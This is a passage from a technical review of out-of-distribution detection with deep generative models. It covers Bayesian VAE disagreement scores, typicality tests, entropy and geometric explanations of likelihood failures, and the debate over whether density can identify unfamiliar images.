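| Trained on → unfamiliar | Average likelihood, SGHMC | WAIC, SGHMC | Disagreement, SGHMC | Standard deviation, SGHMC | Standard deviation, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.953 | 0.996 | 0.199 |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
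| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.604 | 0.624 | 0.804 | 0.925 | 0.713 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.622 | 0.853 | 0.947 | 0.593 |

Bayes by Backprop gave results close to those of SGHMC. WAIC remained weak on three of the four pairs even with 200 models, so a small ensemble can't be its only problem. Glazunov and Zarras attribute the weakness to the mean in WAIC's formula, because likelihoods vary more between images than between models.

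The disagreement score and the standard deviation avoid this because they measure only the variation between models, which removes brightness and other low-level effects that all the models share. If every decoder gave an image 300 extra nats because of its black background, WAIC would rise by 300, but neither of these scores would change.

The standard deviation probably does better because the disagreement score reaches its limit quickly. Suppose the three models gave a familiar coat log-likelihoods of −110, −100 and −90. The coat's disagreement score would be 1.00, the same as the digit's, but its standard deviation would be 10 nats, half the digit's 20.

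Some of the measured spread may not be epistemic uncertainty. Each log-likelihood is estimated from a limited number of codes, and the estimate is noisier when the encoder handles an image badly. The standard deviation may therefore partly measure the encoder's error, as likelihood regret does. That could still help detection, but it would not show that the decoders disagree.

The results depend heavily on the sampling method. SWAG failed on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where its decoders disagreed more about clothes than about digits. It was also the fastest method, adding almost nothing to the training time, whereas Bayes by Backprop took up to five times as long as an ordinary VAE to reach the same likelihoods. SGHMC was somewhat faster than Bayes by Backprop but much slower than SWAG. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had expected SGHMC to need little extra computation because each step uses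 only one gradient, though they acknowledged that it might need more steps.

Scoring is also slow. One importance-sampled estimate took about 0.3 seconds in the likelihood regret experiments, so 200 of them would take about a minute per image at that speed unless they ran in parallel.

### Laplacian autoencoders

Miani and colleagues build a distribution over weights from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight closely. If the loss hardly changes, many values of the weight are plausible. The Laplace approximation turns this into a Gaussian:

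p(θ|training data) ≈ N(θ*, H⁻¹)

Here θ* denotes the trained weights, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. For a single weight, a second derivative of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a second derivative of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 10.

Their model is an ordinary autoencoder, without a predicted variance. Sampling its weights produces a range of codes and reconstructions for the same image, and the spread of either can serve as an OOD score. The simplest procedure trains the autoencoder first and then fits the Gaussian over its weights. On MNIST, the resulting uncertainty grew away from the data, unlike the VAE's predicted variance, but the uncertainty in the reconstructed pixels was only weakly related to the images' content. The sampled networks were also poor individually. Their average reconstruction was good, but the negative log-likelihood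 was 283, compared with 26 when the Gaussian was fitted during training.

In that better version, each training step samples one network from the current Gaussian, moves the centre to improve its reconstruction, and updates the curvature:

H ← (1 − α)H + JᵀJ

J contains the derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the weights, and α makes the influence of earlier steps fade. This update applies to squared error. Training this way favours weights whose neighbours also reconstruct well, so networks drawn at random from the Gaussian are usable.

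The Hessian is the main computational burden. For a network with a million weights it has 10¹² entries, so Miani and colleagues keep only the diagonal. Even computing the diagonal exactly needs memory that grows with the square of the number of output values. On a graphics card with 11 GB, a five-layer network ran out of memory at colour images of about 36 × 36 pixels. They therefore treat the features within a layer as uncorrelated, so that memory use grows only in proportion to the image size. This let them train on 64 × 64 images of faces.

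Miani and colleagues tested detection only on FashionMNIST against MNIST, with codes of two entries. The version that used the Gaussian during training could detect the digits from the spread of either the codes or the reconstructions. Another common way to get varied predictions is to randomly switch off units. An autoencoder that did this separated the datasets well, but gave higher variance to the clothes it was trained on than to the digits. Miani and colleagues also tried Bayes by Backprop and found it too brittle to train, although it was one of the two best methods in Glazunov and Zarras's tests.

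### Keeping a molecular search near valid codes

Uncertainty about the decoder is also useful in chemical design, where researchers look for a molecule with a desired property. They can train a VAE on known molecules, search its latent space for promising codes, and decode those codes into molecules. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that such searches often move too far from the training data, into regions where codes decode to meaningless or invalid results.

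*Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021) presents two ways to prevent this. One rejects codes whose decoder uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The other includes the uncertainty in the model that guides the search, so the search may avoid directions in which the predicted property and the uncertainty rise together, even when the uncertainty is below any threshold. Both aim to make the decoded objects valid more often, and in several experiments the search also found substantially better values of the property. Avoiding invalid candidates matters most when each test is an expensive laboratory experiment.

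This task is easier than detecting unfamiliar images because the search starts from a code, so there is no encoder that could map an unusual input to a code among those of familiar inputs.

Measuring how well a method recognises unfamiliar codes is harder, because codes have no labels. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato sampled 10,000 codes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 in each dimension and decoded them with a model trained on FashionMNIST. They labelled half of the codes unfamiliar, based on how much five image classifiers disagreed about the decoded pictures. Their disagreement score matched these labels better than two scores based on the codes' positions. But the labels also came from disagreement between networks, and almost all the codes, including those labelled familiar, were probably far from any training code.

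### What happens as the training data grow

In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty measures the wrong thing. With unlimited training data, the posterior would shrink to a single setting of the weights, so models drawn from it would no longer disagree, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. A detector based on disagreement could therefore get worse as the training set grew.

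They demonstrated this with a classifier built on features from a network trained on ImageNet. They trained one further layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for that layer's weights. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a classifier with fixed weights.

A Bayesian can reply that a density model still has its likelihood when the sampled models stop disagreeing. A classifier may label a cat as a dog with high confidence however many dogs it was trained on, because it only compares the classes in its training data. But if a VAE could represent the true density, unlimited data would make every sampled model converge to it, and the likelihood would then detect out-of-distribution inputs. On this view, disagreement serves as a warning while data are limited and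 the likelihood is still unreliable.

The reply fails if the VAE cannot represent the true density. Its posterior may then concentrate on models that all give images of house numbers a high likelihood, and neither score would flag those images. Li and colleagues also reject density as a measure of unfamiliarity, even when the model is accurate.

More data also may not remove all uncertainty about the weights of a large network. Take a weight with prior variance 1, and suppose that changing it by one unit changes the output for each training image by j. If the output noise has variance 1, the Laplace approximation gives the weight a posterior variance of 1/(1 + N·j²) after N images. For j = 0.1, this falls from 0.5 after 100 images to about 0.01 after 10,000. For j = 0, it stays at 1 because the training images provide no information about that weight, however many there are. The models being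 averaged would still assign different likelihoods to an unfamiliar image if its likelihood depended on such weights. Li and colleagues' single layer on fixed features allows less of this variation than a full decoder does.

SVHN's house numbers, however, share most of their low-level features with CIFAR-10's photographs, so training on more photographs may well make the models agree about both. One could test this by training Bayesian VAEs on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10 and measuring how well their disagreement detects SVHN. Neither Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato nor Glazunov and Zarras varied the amount of training data in this way.

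## High density where no samples fall

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, yet the images it generates never look like house numbers. This can happen because the likelihood is a probability density, and the probability of a region depends on both its density and its volume. In thousands of dimensions, volume can matter more than density.

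### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 independent entries, one for each colour value in a 32 × 32 image. Its log density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2)·log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

which is highest at the origin. The squared length ‖x‖² of a sample is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each. Samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The log density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats lower than at the origin.

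Almost no samples fall near the peak because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions grows as the 3,072nd power of its radius. Halving the radius from 55.4 to 27.7 raises the log density at the edge by 1,152 nats but lowers the log volume by 2,129 nats, so the smaller ball holds practically no probability.

A biased coin behaves the same way. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence will never come up in practice, because it is only one sequence, while an enormous number of sequences contain about 600 heads.

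Bishop's rule flags only low densities, so it would accept the origin. But the log densities of samples have a standard deviation of about 39 nats, and the origin's is 39 standard deviations above their average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* suggests that generative models also assign high density where no samples fall. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a FashionMNIST model, but the model never produced one.

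### The typical set

The entropy H(p) of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. The typical set contains the sequences of N samples for which

|−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H(p)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small constant. When N is large enough, a sequence drawn from p falls in this set with a probability above 1 − ε.

The definition concerns sequences, but *SCOPED* (2025) describes applying it to a single high-dimensional input as natural too. In the Gaussian example, the 3,072 entries of one sample are treated as a long sequence. The condition becomes ½|3,072 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell at radius 55.4.

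In theory, the origin need not be treated as unusual, because adding the whole ball inside the shell to the typical set would not noticeably change the set's probability. The practical argument for leaving the ball out is that flagging points there causes almost no false alarms.

### A test with two tails

The 2019 typicality test flags a batch of M inputs whose average likelihood is either too low or too high:

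1. Average −log p(x) over the training images, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M held-out familiar images, and record how far each batch's average lies from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away, in either direction.

The fractions of unfamiliar batches flagged were:

| Model and training data → unfamiliar | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
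|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST → NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST → NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces. The false alarm rate on familiar batches was between 1% and 5% in these experiments.

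The test handles the usual failures well with batches of ten images, but not with batches of two. An ordinary t-test, which checks whether two groups have the same mean likelihood, did almost as well. On the VAE with MNIST, the t-test flagged 93% of batches of ten. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking both tails, which one could justify without the theory of typical sets.

The PixelCNN failed on NotMNIST because the letters and the clothes had almost the same distribution of likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CelebA failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for the same reason. The CIFAR images' average likelihood was even closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no batch size could help. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, Glow flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. A simple explanation is that both datasets contain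 small photographs of similar complexity. The paper instead attributes the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two have no classes in common.

For single images, the score is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the training average. Kim and Yoon computed it with two flows, Glow and ResFlow, which is built from residual networks. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using this score instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.887 with ResFlow, but only from 0.081 to 0.493 with Glow. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, it lowered ResFlow's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.770.

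The two-sided score inevitably does somewhat worse than the likelihood when the likelihood already works. If the log-likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are Gaussian with equal spread, and the likelihood has an AUROC of A, the two-sided score has an AUROC of A² + (1 − A)². It therefore raises an AUROC of 0.24 to 0.64, but lowers one of 0.76 to the same value.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) examined this score and density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues proposed. For a flow, DoSE records the likelihood and its two components, and flags images whose values are rare in the training data. Bomatter and colleagues conclude that both methods inherit biases from the likelihood.

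Their alternative tests the distribution of the entries in an image's code and the correlations between them, then uses the more unusual of the two results. If a flow has learned its data well, the thousands of entries in a familiar image's code should look like independent draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. Checking only the code's length is not enough, because a code of the right length can still contain a visible pattern. The method works on single images, and it outperformed likelihood, typicality and DoSE in tests between datasets.

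### Likelihood as entropy plus mismatch

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversed rankings with a short piece of algebra. Let q be the distribution of the images being scored and p the model. By definition,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log p(x)]

The first average is −H(q), so

E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The average number of bits needed to encode images from q with the model p is the entropy of q, which is the minimum for any model, plus the extra bits caused by the mismatch between q and p. Unfamiliar images can therefore need fewer bits than familiar ones, despite a large mismatch, if their entropy is low enough. This can happen even when p describes the familiar data perfectly.

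The bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues published for Glow give a rough idea of the sizes. A model trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN's test images, so their entropy can be no higher than that. A model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 for the same images, so the mismatch is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. Likewise, a model trained on FashionMNIST needs 1.833 bits per dimension for MNIST digits and one trained on the digits needs 1.262, so the mismatch is at least 448 bits per image.

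These are large penalties, but the likelihood alone does not reveal them. CIFAR-10's own test photographs still take about one bit more per dimension to encode than the house numbers, because the low entropy of the house numbers outweighs the mismatch. It is unknown how much of the photographs' code length comes from entropy and how much from Glow's imperfect fit to its own data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wanted to compare the two terms directly, but entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

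The algebra concerns averages, and a difference in averages need not affect most images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore add a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality. If the unfamiliar images have an average log-likelihood μ higher than the familiar ones, a random unfamiliar image outscores a random familiar one with probability at least

1 − (σ_p² + σ_q²)/μ²

where σ_p² and σ_q² are the variances of the two groups' log-likelihoods. For SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model, μ is about 3,300 bits. If both standard deviations were 1,000 bits, the ranking would be wrong for at least 82% of pairs.

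The decomposition also gives a reason why likelihood ratios help. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model p₀ leaves an average of

KL(q ‖ p₀) − KL(q ‖ p)

because H(q) appears in both terms and cancels. The ratio is then low for images that p₀ describes better than p does. This should separate the datasets if p₀ fits the unfamiliar images at least about as well as it fits the familiar ones.

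The typicality test has no such cancellation. It compares the average negative log-likelihood of the images being tested, which is the sum of entropy and mismatch, with the average for familiar images, and different combinations can give the same sum. If familiar images have an entropy of 3.0 bits per dimension and a mismatch of 0.4, the test will accept unfamiliar images with an entropy of 2.0 and a mismatch of 1.4, because both sums are 3.4. Something like this may have happened with the Glow model trained on faces.

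The entropy explanation fails if familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap and the model is perfect, because the mismatch is then infinite and no difference in entropy can outweigh it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that imperfect fit may be part of the problem.

### High density on thin surfaces

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) examines the region around a single image rather than the entropy of a whole dataset. It starts from the rough rule that a region's probability equals its density times its volume.

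Their example is a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one is a thin disc, with standard deviations σ, σ and ε, where ε is tiny. The unfamiliar one is a thin needle, with standard deviations ε, σ and ε, and it receives only a small share δ of the probability. The densities at the two centres have the ratio

needle/disc = δσ/((1 − δ)ε)

With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.001, the density is about 1,000 times higher at the centre of the needle, although the needle produces only one sample in 1,000.

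Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay where the model has concentrated its probability. It is 2 for the disc and 1 for the needle. Near a surface of dimension k, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the probability inside it by about 2ᵏ. A point with high density and low dimension may therefore have very little probability around it.

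This also explains why models fail on images simpler than their training data but not on more varied ones. If a model put high density on a large region of more varied images, that region would contain a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images. Simpler images occupy a smaller region, so a model can put high density on them without ever generating them. This does not explain why a model's density should peak at images of house numbers. For that, Kamkari and colleagues point to the local features that many datasets share.

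To estimate the dimension with a flow, they compute the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to its code and count the singular values above a cut-off. Each singular value measures how far the image moves when the code changes in one direction. They choose the cut-off so that the average dimension of 80 training images agrees with a simpler estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this procedure gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 for a fixed cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰.

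Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is below one threshold or its estimated dimension is below another. The AUROC values for a flow and a diffusion model were:

| Trained on → unfamiliar | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
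| CelebA → SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The method fixes the best-known failures without a second model or outside data, but it barely helps when the unfamiliar images are photographs of similar complexity to the training images.

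The two-threshold values are also optimistic. Two thresholds do not give a single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues used the test labels to find the best detection rate at each false alarm rate over many pairs of thresholds. A pair can have one threshold switched off, so the result can hardly be worse than likelihood alone. In the four comparisons where they also tested the flow's dimension estimate alone, the combined AUROC equalled the higher of the two individual AUROCs. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, dimension alone had an AUROC of 0.014. An operator who does not know which kind of unfamiliar image to expect has to keep both thresholds active and accept the false alarms from each.

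Their experiments also raise a problem for the typical-set account. The flows gave their own generated samples surprisingly low likelihoods. A flow trained on MNIST separated real test digits from FashionMNIST's clothes perfectly, but when generated digits replaced the real ones, the AUROC fell to 0.007. A model's typical set lies, by definition, where its samples fall, and real digits had much higher likelihoods than the samples, so a strict typicality test would reject them too. This may be why the 2019 test worked better when its entropy estimate came from training images. It then detected 69% of NotMNIST batches of 10 and 100% of batches of 25, but none of either size when the estimate came from Glow's samples.

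### Noise in proportion to unfamiliarity

If unfamiliar images escape detection because their entropy is low, raising their entropy should make them easier to detect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s brightness levels has an entropy of log₂(4.13·s) bits per dimension, and images with this noise added have at least that much entropy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 is 2.56 levels, which gives 3.40 bits. No density model can average fewer than 3.40 bits per dimension on images with this much noise, however simple the originals were. That minimum is close to the 3.464 bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged on CIFAR-10 photographs, and it is consistent with Kim and Yoon's finding that noise of about this strength makes SVHN easy to detect.

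A detector cannot add noise only to unfamiliar images, because it has not yet identified them. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), sets the amount of noise for each image using features from a separate network, ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. SPEM compares the test image's features with those stored for the training images and takes the highest cosine similarity, λ. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4·(1 − λ) to the test image and uses the flow's likelihood for the noisy image as the score.

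For example, an image with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise of 0.02, which requires at least 4.4 bits per dimension. An image with a similarity of 0.70 receives noise of 0.12, which requires at least 7.0.

Kim and Yoon also tried two simpler versions. One discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, at a quarter of the strength. The other uses λ alone, without a flow. The AUROC values with ResFlow were:

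| Trained on → unfamiliar | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

The noise contains no information about the image except through its strength, which λ determines. A flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so the noise-only score reflects little more than λ. The detection must therefore come from the features the classifier learned from labelled photographs. Similarity alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten dataset pairs. Kim and Yoon take the result as evidence that entropy influences a flow's likelihood more than an image's content does, and they do not claim that SPEM surpasses similarity alone.

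One test of whether the flow contributed to detection used randomly drawn similarities, with slightly higher values on average for familiar images, so that similarity alone had an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, SPEM reached 0.816. ResFlow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.997 on that pair without any added noise, so adding noise based on a weak similarity signal made detection much worse.

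### From flows to VAEs

Of these papers, only the 2019 one tested its method on a VAE, with good results on batches. The test does not require an exact likelihood. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) scores single images with a diffusion model, using a bound in place of the exact likelihood, and reports significant gains in detection.

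With the ELBO, however, the encoder's error can hide an unusual likelihood. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a log-likelihood 300 nats above the average for familiar images, which would be suspicious, but the encoder's error is also 300 nats larger than usual. The ELBO is the log-likelihood minus this error, so it equals the average for familiar images and the image looks typical.

The entropy decomposition holds for any model with a proper density, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem include VAEs. For the ELBO it gains a third term:

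E_q[−ELBO(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) + average encoder error

Repeating the SVHN calculation with two VAEs would therefore give a lower bound on the mismatch plus the encoder's error, not on the mismatch alone. The decomposition does not apply to a Bernoulli decoder on greyscale images, because its score is not a density.

The geometric account is less certain to apply to VAEs. Kamkari and colleagues expect that one could estimate the dimension from the derivatives of a VAE's decoder, but they have not tried it. Like the decoder's variance, the estimate would depend only on the code, so it would miss unfamiliar images whose codes lie among those of familiar ones. Thin peaks also require a small decoder variance, so they cannot explain why Yong and colleagues' VAEs, whose decoders had a fixed standard deviation of 1, failed on SVHN.

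Bomatter and colleagues' test needs a reversible model and a code with thousands of entries. A test for Gaussian values would have little power on a VAE code of ten entries. SPEM could use a VAE in place of the flow, because noise sets a minimum average negative log-likelihood for every density model and the VAE's negative ELBO can only be higher, but detection would still depend mostly on the classifier.

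## Whether a better density model would solve the problem

Likelihood could fail because current models estimate the density badly, in which case better models should eventually make Bishop's rule work. It could also fail because density is the wrong thing to measure, and then even a perfect model would not make the rule work. Bomatter and colleagues' 2026 paper still describes both views in its background section.

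### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to models that don't match the true data distribution. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with unlimited samples. That distribution would then give house numbers zero probability, and a model that matched it would detect every one. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

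Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to explain how Glow can make this error and still never generate a house number. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect model gives each familiar image a probability of 10⁻⁶. An imperfect model spreads one ten-thousandth of the total probability evenly over the unfamiliar images, so each of them has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each familiar image has 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶. Every unfamiliar image is now more probable than any familiar one, yet the model generates an unfamiliar image only once in 10,000 samples. The average negative log-likelihood of the familiar images rises from 13.8155 nats to 13.8156.

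Judging by the bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, Glow's error could be far smaller than this. Suppose there are 2⁶³¹⁹ equally likely house numbers, the most that 2.057 bits per dimension would allow, and that the CIFAR-10 model gives each one a probability of 2⁻⁷³³⁹, which corresponds to its average of 2.389 bits per dimension on house numbers. All the house numbers together would then hold only 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the model's probability. Moving this share back to the photographs would improve the training objective by too little to measure. A model could therefore keep getting better at predicting held-out photographs without correcting the error.

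Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ with an extra term that lowers the probability of unfamiliar images, and its likelihoods for familiar images did not get worse. The architecture can therefore represent a solution that avoids the failure, but ordinary training does not find it. However, the extra term needs examples of unfamiliar images.

Later experiments suggest that the error is systematic. Lu and colleagues retrained models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest estimated density, and then on just one of those images. The models still gave simple images higher densities, which is hard to explain if the densities correctly describe the training data. The same preference appeared in autoregressive models (the family that includes PixelCNN), flows and diffusion models, so a stronger model of a familiar kind may not remove it.

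### Objections to the typical set

On the typical-set account, house numbers could have a high density under the true distribution of photographs, even though samples from it almost never look like house numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the supports of the two distributions, the regions in which they can produce samples, would then overlap. No detector can separate overlapping distributions without error, even with exact knowledge of the familiar one. They find this implausible for photographs and house numbers. However, the theorem only establishes that the error is above zero, and it could be as small as one image in a trillion.

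When the supports overlap, a wrong model can also detect out-of-distribution data better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so they knew its density exactly. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them for only 50 passes. The second model fit the data worse (3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45) but detected CelebA's faces slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.96), because its errors lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the in-distribution images.

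They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set leaves out the sequence of all heads. Replacing one typical sequence with all heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, because all heads is more likely than the sequence it replaced. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't justify treating all heads as unfamiliar.

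Li and colleagues similarly object that whether a point looks typical depends on which property one chooses to measure. In the earlier Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, the origin looks atypical because of its length. It looks typical if one measures the average of the entries instead, which is close to 0 for samples and exactly 0 at the origin. A point whose entries all equal 1 has exactly the right length, but its average is 55 standard deviations from 0.

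### No test detects everything

Zhang and colleagues prove that every OOD score has some unfamiliar distribution against which it does no better than chance. Their example takes points from a round two-dimensional Gaussian and rotates each one about the origin until it lies on a single diagonal line. The line is easy to tell from the original cloud on a plot, but the Gaussian's density depends only on distance from the origin, which the rotation doesn't change. The moved points' densities therefore have the same distribution as before. The likelihood has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and so does the typicality score, because it uses only the likelihood.

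The general proof follows the same idea. A score reduces each input to one number, so many different inputs usually share a score. A new distribution can therefore produce each score as often as the familiar data do, while assigning different probabilities to the inputs that share a score. The proof applies to perfect density models, likelihood ratios and classifiers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after researchers have specified which unfamiliar distributions matter.

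### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, challenge the use of density more directly. They propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on how the input is encoded, as long as the encoding is continuous and loses no information. When a detector relies on density, the result can depend on the encoding.

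For example, suppose a factory makes cubes with sides x between 0 and 1 cm, and the density of x is 2x. One could describe the same cubes by the area of a face, x², or by volume, x³. Changing from x to z = f(x) divides the density by the slope of f:

p(z) = p(x)/|f′(x)|

For cubes with sides of 0.2 cm and 0.9 cm, this gives:

| Description | Density, small cube | Density, large cube |
|---|---|---|
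| Side, x | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| Face area, x² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume, x³ | 3.33 | 0.74 |

Bishop's rule flags small cubes if the data are side lengths and large cubes if they are volumes. If the data are face areas, it can't rank the cubes. Every density in the table is exact, and 4% of the cubes have sides below 0.2 cm in all three descriptions.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any positive density and nearly any ranking of the inputs, some continuous and reversible change of coordinates gives the inputs densities in that order. The change only has to stretch or compress one coordinate. In coordinates where the data are uniform, the typicality test accepts every input. Requiring the data to follow a standard Gaussian doesn't help either, because a further change of coordinates can preserve the Gaussian while exchanging the densities of any two points. So even if the codes of familiar images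 followed a VAE's prior exactly, this would not determine which images lie near the prior's centre.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixels are not the natural coordinates for images, because pixel values already reflect choices about sensors, processing and resizing. They also construct an example in pixel space. In a picture of 15,625 pixels, almost all are near black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a certain dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a person, but they have the same density as the near-black ones, because white is about 1,000 times rarer and fills a volume of colour space 1,000 times smaller. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice.

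The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same slope.

### The missing density

Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to arrive at the same ratio as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, p(x|OOD)/p(x). A density model supplies only the denominator, and they argue that, in general, knowing p(x) gives no information about the ratio.

In their example, familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density rises with the value, so the best detector flags large values, with an AUROC of 0.92. A perfect density model also flags large negative values, because they have low density too, and this lowers its AUROC to 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean at −10 fits the familiar data very badly, with a KL divergence of 50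 nats. But its density falls steadily over the range where nearly all the data lie, so it matches the best detector's AUROC of 0.92.

The bad model scores higher only because its error happens to be in the direction away from the unfamiliar data. If the unfamiliar mean were −2, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. The example shows that better density estimation can worsen detection of a particular kind of unfamiliar data, but it is not a reason to prefer a bad model when the kind of unfamiliar data is not known in advance.

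Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one for each ImageNet class, to the features of a ResNet-50 image classifier. When they gradually replaced the fitted covariance with an identity matrix, the likelihood of familiar data fell, but detection of other ImageNet categories steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA and tested them against CIFAR-10. The models with the lowest likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, models with higher likelihoods had lower AUROCs.

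The Diffusion Transformer, a much larger model trained on all of ImageNet-1K, also failed when Li and colleagues tested it on 256 × 256 images. With its training loss as the OOD score, it failed badly on photographs of textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist's plants and animals. It often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although it had not been trained on the texture dataset.

None of these models is close to perfect, so their failures don't refute Zhang and colleagues. If Glow assigns as little total probability to images of house numbers as the estimate above suggests, a model's likelihood on familiar images provides almost no information about its densities elsewhere.

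Li and colleagues also object that a density may be too detailed for the task. Suppose half of a dataset shows 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half 10 breeds of cat, with each breed equally common within its half. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign a typical dog one hundredth the likelihood of a typical cat. That is correct, but useless to someone who only wants to detect other species. For that purpose, the model should be fitted to a coarser representation that records only "dog" or "cat".

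### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that the ratio would be the best score if both distributions were known. They disagree about whether a detector can manage without p(x|OOD). It can if the supports don't overlap, because the true density of the familiar data is then zero at every unfamiliar input. As Zhang and colleagues point out in reply to Le Lan and Dinh, no change of coordinates can make a zero density positive. This argument doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' example, where the two Gaussians overlap by construction.

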